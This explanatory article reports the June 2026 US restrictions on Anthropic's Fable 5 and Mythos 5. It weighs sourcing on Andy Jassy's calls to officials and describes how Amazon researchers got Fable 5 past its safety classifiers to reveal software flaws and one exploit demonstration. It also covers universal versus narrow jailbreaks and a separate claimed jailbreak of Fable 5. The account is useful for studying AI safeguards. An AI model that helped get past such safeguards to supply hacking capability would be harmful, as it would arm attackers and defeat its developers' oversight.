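# Andy Jassy's reported role in the June 2026 US restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

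## Amazon, Anthropic and the two restricted models

On 11 June 2026 Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, reportedly told the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards of Fable 5, an AI model released two days earlier by the San Francisco company Anthropic. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, as Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. The order and the shutdown are on the public record, but the evidence for the phone call is weaker. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) attributes its account of the call to two unnamed sources familiar with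 Amazon.

### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch post of 9 June, describes how Fable 5, the public version, screens requests. If a request touches on hacking, biology or chemistry, or appears to be an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, the screening system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and notifies the user. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 is effectively equal to Mythos 5. Anthropic released Mythos 5, with the hacking safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

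In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), unnamed sources say Amazon reached "portions" of Mythos, while Anthropic describes a jailbreak of Fable 5. Both descriptions can fit the same event, because anyone who gets past Fable 5's safeguards is using the Mythos model. The two sides disagree about how much of the model's ability Amazon was able to access.

Anthropic had spent the spring telling people how dangerous that ability was. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, described an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws in software that an attacker can use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of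 video software code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to take full control of a machine. It found nearly all the flaws without human steering.

The same skill is just as useful to an attacker, and Anthropic said it would not put Mythos Preview on general release. It first wanted safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test them on a weaker model. Nine weeks later it judged the safeguards good enough and launched Fable 5. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, described it as the first wide release from this more powerful tier. The April warnings are probably a large part of why a hole in Fable 5's safeguards could alarm a Treasury Secretary.

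In the meantime there was Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations a Mythos model so that they can find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers do. Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It enlarged the list afterwards, to the displeasure of some officials. Members could move up to Mythos 5 when it came out in June. (In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would move them into a broader verification programme for security professionals.)

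### Safety classifiers and jailbreaks

Fable 5's screening system consists mainly of safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that run alongside the main model, scan its inputs and outputs, and block whatever looks dangerous. Requests about hacking are hard to screen because defenders and attackers ask for much the same things. A request to list the flaws in a piece of code may come from the engineer who maintains it or from someone planning to break in.

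In a technical post that followed Fable 5's return, Anthropic set out where it wants the line to run:

- Ransomware, other malware and sabotage of physical systems: block.
- Work that security professionals do every day but that could cause serious harm in the wrong hands, such as writing exploits (code that turns a flaw into an attack): block. This includes finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find.
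- Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find: allow in many cases, though the classifiers still stop a large fraction.
- Secure coding, debugging and fixing known flaws: allow.

Anthropic published this list after the quarrel over Amazon's finding, so it is better evidence of where the company draws the line now than of what it promised on 9 June. The launch post said, more vaguely, that the classifiers covered exploitation and "offensive cyber tasks in a broader sense".

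Anthropic deliberately has the classifiers block a large fraction of low-risk requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin. For Fable 5, the company made the margin wider than for any earlier model and accepted that users would find the false alarms annoying.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour and little else, while a universal one unlocks a wide range. In the launch post, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as any method that lets a user work with a model "as if its safeguards were not present". A universal jailbreak of Fable 5's hacking safeguards would in effect give any subscriber access to Mythos 5. With a narrow one, a user would get a single kind of help and have to supply the rest of the attack.

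Anthropic said at launch that it probably couldn't rule out universal jailbreaks, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch. An outside bug bounty, which rewards testers for finding holes, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The UK government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short first round of testing. Narrow jailbreaks were almost certain. It was therefore not remarkable in itself that somebody found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days, and the argument since has been over how serious this one was.

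Some of the terms used to describe the jailbreaks are Anthropic's own. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June, described a "narrow potential jailbreak". By 30 June the company was classing every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far as "minor", a milder category for those that get into the safety margin, or slightly into ambiguous territory, without reaching the core harmful behaviours. The two labels do not necessarily conflict, and the launch post had already mentioned "more minor jailbreaks". But Anthropic was grading a failure of its own product, and it acknowledged that the industry had no agreed scale for doing so.

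### Export controls

An export control forbids supplying a technology to foreign countries or persons without a government licence. Under the US "deemed export" standard, giving a technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. The order of 12 June covered any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

The government's order barred only foreigners, so on paper American citizens could have kept using both models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company had taken both models offline by about 10 p.m. Eastern Time. However, a source at Anthropic told Axios that officials had phoned that afternoon, before the letter arrived, to demand a full takedown.

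### Amazon's several roles

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and has put in at least $13 billion since 2023. Neither Jassy nor Amazon has a seat on Anthropic's board, though some accounts of the episode say otherwise. Anthropic names seven directors, none of them from Amazon: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. *Anthropic* (Palazzolo, 2026), an organisation chart for The Information last updated on 18 May, lists the same people.

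Amazon's shares would not give it a say in choosing Anthropic's directors. Stockholders elect part of the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose members have no financial stake in the company, appoints the majority. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the first-quarter report to the US securities regulator, Amazon describes its holding as nonvoting preferred stock and convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Amazon bought more nonvoting stock in the second quarter, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*. Any influence Amazon has over Anthropic comes from money and computing capacity.

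AWS rents Anthropic cloud services and chips. Amazon announced with its first-quarter results that Anthropic would secure up to five gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own line of AI chips, measured by the electricity they draw. Amazon also resells Claude models to AWS customers through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced access to even the restricted April model for an approved list of organisations. Fable 5 was also available through AWS, so both Amazon and Anthropic lost a product in the shutdown.

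As a Glasswing partner, AWS had been using Mythos Preview to look for flaws since the spring. Amazon presumably had staff who knew how a Mythos model behaves without Fable 5's filters, so their assessment of a jailbreak carries some weight.

Amazon also has a stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Anthropic's chief rival. In the first quarter of 2026 it invested $15 billion in OpenAI and agreed to buy up to $35 billion more of its stock. The two companies arranged for services that use OpenAI's models to run on AWS, and OpenAI committed to about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. A customer who lost access to Fable 5 in June might well have turned to another model that Amazon sells.

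The US government is also an Amazon customer, and Amazon lists the US Air Force among the organisations with new AWS agreements. In a statement to GeekWire about the reported calls, an Amazon spokesperson said the company has many public-sector customers and that it is not uncommon for governments to ask its advice on security risks. A supplier in that position has good reason to pass on a security finding, and also has reason to want officials' goodwill.

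### The people and the Pentagon dispute

Five people recur in the accounts of June. Jassy runs Amazon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of its co-founders, is a prominent public advocate of AI safety. Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, had been leading the administration's response to Anthropic's Mythos models, largely because Mythos-powered attacks could threaten the global financial system, which explains why a warning about software flaws would go to him. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent the order; his department oversees export controls. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly President Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, was advising the administration by June. He had criticized Anthropic for some time, and in October 2025 he accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it talked up dangers to get rules that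 would suit it.

By June the administration and Anthropic were already in litigation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026. That day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk" to national security, a label the government had never before applied to an American business. Hegseth also forbade defence contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, a ban that on its face would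 have applied to Amazon.

The Pentagon issued two such designations under different laws, as Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) explain in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, and the courts have split over them. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and the contractor ban as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, with one judge dissenting. Jassy spoke to Bessent before either ruling. By then, Lin had temporarily blocked the measures before her in March, and the Washington court had heard argument on 19 May. According to Herrera and Nolan, relations had seemed to improve after April, when Anthropic coordinated the release of Mythos Preview with US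 security agencies.

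## What news reports say Jassy told officials

Most of what the public knows about Jassy's calls comes from news reports published between 13 and 18 June 2026, which relied on unnamed sources. Some were close to Amazon and others to the White House, and their accounts differ in ways that tend to suit each source.

### How the story came out

The technology news site The Information broke the story on Saturday 13 June, the day after the order, in a four-byline exclusive titled *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*. According to GeekWire, the article cited two people familiar with conversations between Jassy and senior officials. These sources could work at Amazon or in government.

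Reuters first reported the story secondhand in Sultan's *Amazon CEO raised concerns about Anthropic AI models before Trump crackdown*, which credited The Information and said that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. By mid-afternoon in Washington, Reuters had its own source, a "person familiar with the matter", cited in the version published by The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). The new source added no detail about Jassy. Reuters reused the sentence that Sultan had attributed to The Information, in which Jassy was "among tech leaders who raised concerns to senior Trump administration officials". Reuters had therefore confirmed only the existing claim, and its source may have been one of The Information's two. A fuller version of the Reuters report, Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI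 models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), credited The Information and noted that Amazon had not confirmed whether it spoke to officials.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Jassy had told Bessent and others that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information that could help in a cyberattack. GeekWire repeated the Journal's account, and so did Constantin (2026), in *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, late on the same Saturday. GeekWire's summary omits how many sources the Journal had and whose side they were on. Those details matter because the Journal seems to have been the first to name Bessent.

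By six that evening, Semafor had published *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), which cited an unnamed "person close to the White House". This person said that Amazon had informed the government about the jailbreak and that Jassy had been in contact with members of the administration about it. It does not quite follow that Jassy first delivered the finding.

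Axios reported that weekend that an "urgent report from Amazon" had set off a scramble inside the White House. It cited unnamed "sources familiar" who said that Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June to share a report on the jailbreak. The article did not mention Jassy. Most of its other unnamed sources spoke for the government or for Anthropic.

Politico reconstructed the 24 hours before the order, and other outlets retold its account. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* included Jassy's warning among the events. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the government asked Amazon for feedback on Anthropic's new model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), published on 14 June, brought this detail, the most important in the account, to a wider audience. Politico also spoke to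 senior White House officials, so it had sources on both sides of the conversation.

On Monday 15 June Axios returned to the subject, this time naming both men. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) stated as fact, without citing a source, that Jassy had called Bessent on Thursday, worried that Mythos and Fable could be jailbroken. The article's unnamed sources are an administration official, a White House official, a person familiar with the administration's thinking and a person close to Anthropic. Three of the four lean towards the government and none is from Amazon. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes a widely read blog, remarked on how heavily the article relied on such sources and called it the best collection of "behind-the-scenes gossip" about the affair so far. On the same day The Information spent almost nine minutes of its video programme on why Jassy had warned the administration.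 By then, two days after the first report, it was no longer much disputed that he had.

The last report was Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction for Fortune, published on 18 June. They spoke to more than half a dozen people on various sides, and two of them, both familiar with Amazon, gave the account of how the calls came about.

### The fullest account

In the version that Herrera and Nolan give, events ran as follows:

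1. After the launch on 9 June, Amazon researchers stress-tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak, which they wrote up.
2. Amazon promptly notified Anthropic.
3. On Thursday 11 June Jassy was on a call with White House officials. The two sides had scheduled it in advance, and its subject had nothing to do with Anthropic's model.
4. Jassy brought up the jailbreak during that call.
5. The officials encouraged him to raise it directly with Bessent.
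6. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He described the jailbreak and stressed that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him, including those from other companies. (Frontier models are the most capable ones available at a given time.)

The two people familiar with Amazon are the cited sources for the scheduled call, Jassy's mention of the jailbreak and the referral to Bessent. Herrera and Nolan cite no source for what Jassy then told Bessent, or for the statement that Amazon had notified Anthropic. The same two people presumably supplied those details.

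This version flatters Amazon. In it, Jassy mentions a flaw in passing, is sent to the Treasury Secretary and then widens the subject to the whole industry, which makes him look much less like an informer than if he had called officials to report a company he had invested in. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees were joking that the company had "snitched", so Amazon's people had a reason to care about the difference. The account may still be true, since people close to Amazon are also the most likely to know what was on Jassy's calendar.

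Herrera and Nolan write that the affair began "almost by accident", but that describes the first conversation at most. Jassy had time to think between the two calls, however short the gap, and he spoke to Bessent on purpose. Herrera and Nolan say they do not know whether he expected export controls to follow, but they consider it almost certain that he knew how strained relations were between Anthropic and the administration. Neither they nor Axios reports that Jassy asked for a ban or any other particular remedy.

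Only this account reports that Jassy was worried about all frontier models, so the claim deserves some caution. If he did say it, the administration did not act on it. An official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. Another official told The Information that the order concerned Anthropic's response in particular. Perhaps Bessent heard the general point and set it aside, or Jassy made it less forcefully than people friendly to Amazon remember.

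The outlets also differ on how definite the warning was. In the Journal's version, Jassy said researchers had obtained the information. In Axios' version of 15 June, he was concerned that the models *could* be jailbroken, which Anthropic had conceded at launch. The Journal's wording is more plausible because Amazon already had a written finding, and a warning that safeguards might fail in principle would have given Bessent very little information. Herrera and Nolan, Albergotti, Reuters and Axios all paraphrase Jassy without quoting anything he said on either call.

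### Where the accounts conflict

| Account | What happened | Who heard it | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, 13 June, as relayed by GeekWire | Jassy spoke with officials before the order | Senior officials | Two people familiar with the conversations |
| Wall Street Journal, 13 June, as relayed by GeekWire | Jassy said researchers had got cyberattack information out of Fable 5 | Bessent and others | Number and side not passed on |
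| Reuters, 13 June, as carried by Arab News | Jassy was one of several tech leaders who raised concerns | Senior officials | One person familiar with the matter |
| Albergotti, 13 June | Amazon informed the government; Jassy was in contact about it | Members of the administration | One person close to the White House |
| Axios, first article | Amazon called on Thursday night to share a report | Administration officials | "Sources familiar", number not given |
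| Politico, as relayed by Nolan | The government asked Amazon for feedback on the model | The government | One person familiar with Amazon's discussions |
| Axios, 15 June | Jassy called Bessent on Thursday | Bessent | None given for this claim |
| Herrera and Nolan, 18 June | Jassy mentioned the jailbreak on a scheduled call, then spoke to Bessent | White House officials, then Bessent | Two people familiar with Amazon |

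The hardest conflict to resolve is who approached whom. Politico's source says the government asked Amazon about the model, while Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy raised the matter himself. Both versions come from people who know Amazon's side, and both, in different ways, make the company look less like the instigator.

The two accounts can be reconciled in two ways. Officials may have asked Amazon about Fable 5 around the time of its release, in which case Jassy was telling them something they already wanted to know, and "almost by accident" is misleading. Or Jassy may have mentioned the jailbreak first, officials then asked to hear more, and a person at Amazon later described this as the government asking for feedback. The second reading requires fewer unreported events. But Nolan relays the request as one for feedback "on the new Anthropic model", which sounds broader than a follow-up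 question about one jailbreak and so favours an earlier request.

Nolan wrote on 14 June that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 at the White House's request or on its own initiative. Four days later, Nolan and Herrera described the researchers as busy stress-testing the model but gave no reason for the work. Amazon had little need for an official request, since it resells Anthropic's models and had been working with Mythos Preview for two months. Its public statement about advising governments is consistent with either account. No outlet has found a second source for Politico's claim, which remains possible but unconfirmed.

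The accounts of a passing remark and an urgent call are easier to reconcile. Axios' first article says Amazon called officials on Thursday night with a report to share. Fortune describes a scheduled call and then a conversation with Bessent, but gives no time of day for either. All of this could have happened on the same Thursday. Jassy may have mentioned the jailbreak during the day and then spoken to Bessent, before Amazon sent over the report and talked officials through it that evening. If so, Axios' sources became involved late, when the matter was already urgent, while Fortune's sources knew how it had started. No outlet has reported this whole sequence, and nobody has said who gave the government the written report.

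Only Herrera and Nolan say that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the flaw. Fable 5 came out on a Tuesday and Jassy spoke to Bessent that Thursday, so Anthropic could have had at most two days' notice, and probably less. Security researchers usually give a company time to fix a flaw before telling others about it.

Anthropic's actions on Friday 12 June are consistent with an early warning from Amazon but do not prove one. Its officials argued to the administration that the jailbreak Amazon had found was simple and that other models could do the same. They evidently knew what Amazon had found, even though, according to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government's 1 p.m. call had given no details of the threat. They could have learned it from Amazon days before or that same afternoon, or from officials in the later calls. According to Albergotti, David Sacks posted on X that the administration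 notified Anthropic of the jailbreak, which neither supports nor rules out an earlier notice from Amazon. The unnamed Anthropic sources quoted by Axios and Fortune do not say when Amazon first got in touch.

Bessent is the only person the original reporting names as having heard from Jassy. The Journal mentions others without identifying them, and Herrera and Nolan report that unnamed White House officials were on the first call. Politico named several people, but as participants in tense calls with Amodei, by which time they were arguing with Anthropic about the finding. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* summarises Politico's list, which includes Bessent, Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Lutnick and Cairncross may have heard about the finding from Jassy, from Bessent or from the document.

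### How details shifted in retelling

Benzinga and many other outlets repeated this reporting without adding their own sources. Several details changed in the retelling, and a few of those changes affect how large Jassy's role appears.

Axios wrote that calls came from Amazon and "at least five other companies", which makes at least six in total. GeekWire reported that Amazon was among at least five. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* counted Amazon separately from the five but omitted "at least". These counting errors are small, but the number of companies affects how much Amazon stood out.

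Reports also differ on the day Jassy gave his warning. Herrera and Nolan and both Axios articles put it on Thursday, but in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, the correspondent said that he raised his concerns on Friday. The administration had a night and most of a working day between hearing of the jailbreak and issuing the order, and during that time officials took other companies' calls and talked to Anthropic. A Friday warning would have meant that the order came within hours.

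Many accounts also blurred which model Amazon had tested. It was Fable 5, but Nolan's headline of 14 June described the White House as shutting down "Anthropic's Mythos model", and Axios wrote of a jailbreak of Mythos and Fable. In July, Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) still described the problem as one that Amazon had found in both. The looser wording is defensible because the two products share a model, but a reader could easily conclude that Amazon had broken into Mythos 5, the restricted product. Amazon already had authorised access to that product's predecessor.

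Nolan's retelling of Semafor's report contains a more consequential change. Albergotti had reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, and said it was unclear how. In Nolan's version, the government suspected that the group had already used the jailbreak Amazon discovered. Albergotti's article, as updated on the evening of 13 June, does not connect the group to that jailbreak. If Nolan's version were true, Jassy would have been warning Bessent about a jailbreak that a foreign adversary was already using, and the case for a drastic response would look much stronger. An earlier version of Albergotti's article may have read differently, but the claim currently has no visible source.

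Some outlets confused who had reported what. Moneywise's *Amazon CEO reportedly flagged Anthropic’s new AI models as a security threat* attributed the story to the Journal and said that Reuters, TechCrunch and The Information had later echoed it, although The Information published first. Miami Herald's *Amazon CEO just made things uncomfortable for Anthropic* credited the Journal with tracing the shutdown to a phone call, then cited TechCrunch for what Jassy had said on the call. Counting each of these outlets as a separate confirmation would make the evidence seem much broader than it is.

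The claim that Jassy caused the order became firmer as the story was repeated. Constantin's headline says that Jassy "reportedly triggered" the crackdown, but the summary underneath says without qualification that his warning "triggered the order". A source who knows that a call took place can confirm it, but saying that it caused the order requires a judgement about what officials would have done otherwise.

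### How far the unnamed sources can be trusted

Adding up the sources gives an inflated total because the same people often talk to several reporters. The Information had two, Reuters one, Semafor one, Fortune two and Politico at least one who knew Amazon's side, plus however many the Journal and Axios had. Two people familiar with Amazon and one close to the White House could account for every source on Jassy's contacts that these outlets describe. "Familiar with" a conversation can mean that a person was on the line, read a note of it or heard about it from a colleague. None of these outlets describes a source as having been on a call with Jassy.

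Even so, the central claim that Jassy was in touch with the administration about the jailbreak is fairly secure. Someone close to the White House and people familiar with Amazon both say he was, and they had different interests in saying so. Amazon has declined to discuss the matter but did not deny it in its statements to Reuters, GeekWire, Axios and Fortune. Evidence of a written Amazon report comes from named sources. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic gave a copy, discussed it with Axios, and Andrew Morris, another security expert, described its contents to the Journal.

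It is also likely that Jassy spoke to Bessent in particular, and that he did so on the Thursday. The Journal, Axios and Fortune all name Bessent, and Axios and Fortune agree on the day. The scheduled call, the referral and the remark about all frontier models are reported only from Amazon's side. A single person could have supplied all three details, either to make Jassy look cautious or because they remembered the events accurately.

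According to IAPP's summary of Politico, officials were unmoved by Amodei's arguments because they felt that Amazon's findings gave them "proof" of a national security problem. They may well have seen it that way, but the administration was already in court over its treatment of Anthropic and could benefit from saying that the alarm came from one of the company's own investors. Officials therefore had reason to make Jassy's part sound decisive, while people close to Amazon had reason to make it sound small and incidental. Unnamed sources are therefore least reliable on how much the warning influenced officials.

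## What Amazon's researchers found and how it was tested

Amazon's researchers wrote down their finding and Anthropic has since tested it, so it is easier to check than Jassy's phone calls. The researchers got Fable 5 to point out software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from revealing. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic accepts all of this, and the dispute is about how dangerous it was.

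### What is in the report

The Amazon report does not appear to be public. The fullest description comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, who set up the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic asked her to assess the document before the government imposed the controls, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. Luta Security published her account, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, after the order.

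The researchers, she writes, tested Fable 5, a Mythos model and a version of Opus on open-source code with flaws listed in public catalogues and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 at first refused to help. The researchers found a way round the refusal, then needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into working scripts.

The flaws she describes were all either already catalogued or planted by the researchers. The planted ones are better evidence of skill, because a model has to find them by reading the code, whereas it may recognise a catalogued flaw from its training data. Their value as evidence depends on how well the researchers hid them, which nobody has said. Neither kind resembles the unknown flaws in heavily tested software that had made Mythos Preview alarming in April.

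According to GeekWire, Andrew Morris, the founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told The Wall Street Journal that the report showed Fable 5 turning up bugs in at least four programs. It is unclear whether Morris had read the whole document, since Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had. Officials evidently knew its contents, and Anthropic later spent two weeks reviewing the report and its evidence with the government and Amazon. The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, calls the document "the White House's report", but its description of the contents matches Moussouris's, and Anthropic attributes the research to Amazon.

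The accounts differ on the exploit code. iClarified's *Amazon CEO May Have Triggered the Global Shutdown of Anthropic's Newest AI* (2026), which summarises the Journal's report of 13 June, says there was no evidence that the researchers had reached Fable 5's ability to write working exploits. Anthropic's statement the night before had mentioned only the identification of flaws, and the company did not disclose the single demonstration until 30 June. Moussouris writes of scripts that test whether a repair works, which could be the same code as the demonstration. Such a script has to try to trigger the flaw, so a defender's test may also give an attacker a starting point. Code that only triggers a flaw is well short of a usable attack, which would explain why the Journal did not count it.

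Some coverage conflates Amazon's findings with a separate jailbreak claim from the same week, which is not evidence for or against them. Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots on X covering chemistry, explosives and hacking. Anthropic told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that Fable 5 had not produced some of these outputs and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. It added that the separate safety classifiers keep running even when a user talks the model out of its own refusals. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that both claims alarmed officials. Anthropic understood on 12 June, however, that the government had received one potential jailbreak, and the company identified Amazon's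 report as the likely basis of the order.

### Anthropic's comparison with weaker models

Anthropic's main argument is that other models can do what Fable 5 did. On 12 June it said that publicly available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass. By 30 June it had tested more models and reported that many less capable ones could identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

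Anthropic named all eight models it tried on the exploit demonstration, and each could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5. Five were Anthropic's own: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. The others were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line, so its success suggests that this code was not hard to write.

Anthropic argues that a jailbreak does harm only to the extent that it gives attackers something they could not otherwise get. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would add nothing today because every scanner detects the flaw.

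Some evidence from outside the company supports the comparison. Amazon's researchers also tested a version of Opus, and Moussouris mentions a refusal only from Fable 5. If Opus answered without refusing, the Amazon report showed a less capable Claude model doing this kind of work without a jailbreak. Moussouris does not say how well Opus did.

Anthropic designed and graded these tests while it was trying to get its product back on sale. It published the outcome without the number of attempts, the success rates or the instructions it gave each model. "Could produce" may mean every time or once in fifty tries, and the difference matters to an attacker with a lot of code to search. It also matters whether the testers pointed the weaker models to the right part of the code.

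A more basic limitation is that the tests cover only the flaws in one report. Weak and strong models get the same result on easy flaws, so the comparison can't distinguish them. The model behind Fable 5's safeguards was Mythos 5, so a method that got it to point out easy flaws might also get it to point out harder ones in other code. To find out, a tester would have to use Amazon's method on software whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find, and see whether the classifiers intervened. Anthropic says the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". This is consistent with every description of the report, but Anthropic has not described such a test.

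The method might have failed on harder material. The classifiers also scan the model's answers, and Anthropic wants them to block any that reveal flaws other models cannot find. They might therefore allow an answer about a simple bug but block one about a hard bug. This assumes the system works as intended, though, and Amazon had just shown that it did not always do so.

### Why Anthropic places the finding in its safety margin

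Anthropic also argues that what Amazon unlocked lay in the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that Fable 5 blocks only as a precaution. Finding flaws that other tools can already find falls largely within that margin. On this view, Amazon's researchers remained far from the behaviour the safeguards exist to prevent. Anthropic calls the result a "borderline case" that involved only routine defensive work.

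The margin was wide. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 before the shutdown because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. A wide margin also makes minor jailbreaks more common, because the more harmless work the classifiers block, the more often someone who gets past them reaches nothing dangerous.

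The exploit demonstration fits this account less well than the bug-finding does. Anthropic lists exploit writing among the things it blocks, and specifically rules out generating exploits automatically. It makes an exception for vulnerabilities that other models can find, but not for exploits that other models can write. One item in the Amazon report therefore seems to fall outside the margin under the company's own categories. Anthropic could reply that the researchers needed manual steps, so the generation was hardly automatic, and that eight other models could write the same code. The second reply shows that the code did little harm, but not that the classifiers were right to let it through.

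### The administration's view

Officials did not accept these arguments in June. They maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking capabilities, according to Herrera and Nolan. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached "portions" of Mythos that posed a national security threat.

David Sacks made the argument publicly on 13 June in a post on X, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. He wrote that the guardrails separate the consumer product from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and that he found it difficult to call a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon anything other than serious. Sacks was judging the jailbreak by the capabilities the safeguard was meant to block, whereas Anthropic was judging it by the output it had produced, so the comparison with GPT-5.5 could seem decisive to Anthropic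 and irrelevant to Sacks.

Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 supports the administration's case. The company says the model finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) adds that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the test ranges that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to measure hacking ability. Amazon bypassed the safeguards within two days of the launch. Officials could reasonably suspect that the safeguards had other weaknesses, and they had no way to list them by Friday afternoon. *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, a newsletter from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, says that if people could easily jailbreak the safeguards, Fable could present national security risks large enough to prompt government intervention in other technologies.

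A single bypass is weak evidence for that "if", especially one that needed manual work to produce results. But according to iClarified's summary of the Journal's reporting, security researchers tested Amazon's findings before officials settled on restrictions. The summary does not name the researchers or give their results. If they confirmed that the method worked, which Anthropic now accepts, the severity of the bypass would still have been a matter of judgement. In the published accounts, no official points to a particular flaw or piece of code in the report that an attacker could not have got elsewhere. Anthropic complained on 12 June that the government had so far given it only verbal evidence.

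### Outside assessments

Moussouris went further than Anthropic in playing down the finding. She wrote that asking a model to repair code, explain the repair and test it "is not a guardrail bypass" but the most valuable thing AI can do for defenders. She told The Atlantic that it was "the model working as intended". These statements are hard to reconcile with Fable 5's initial refusal, or with Anthropic's description of the technique as a bypass of its safeguards. Her stronger point is that blocking the behaviour would do more harm than good because it is so useful to defenders.

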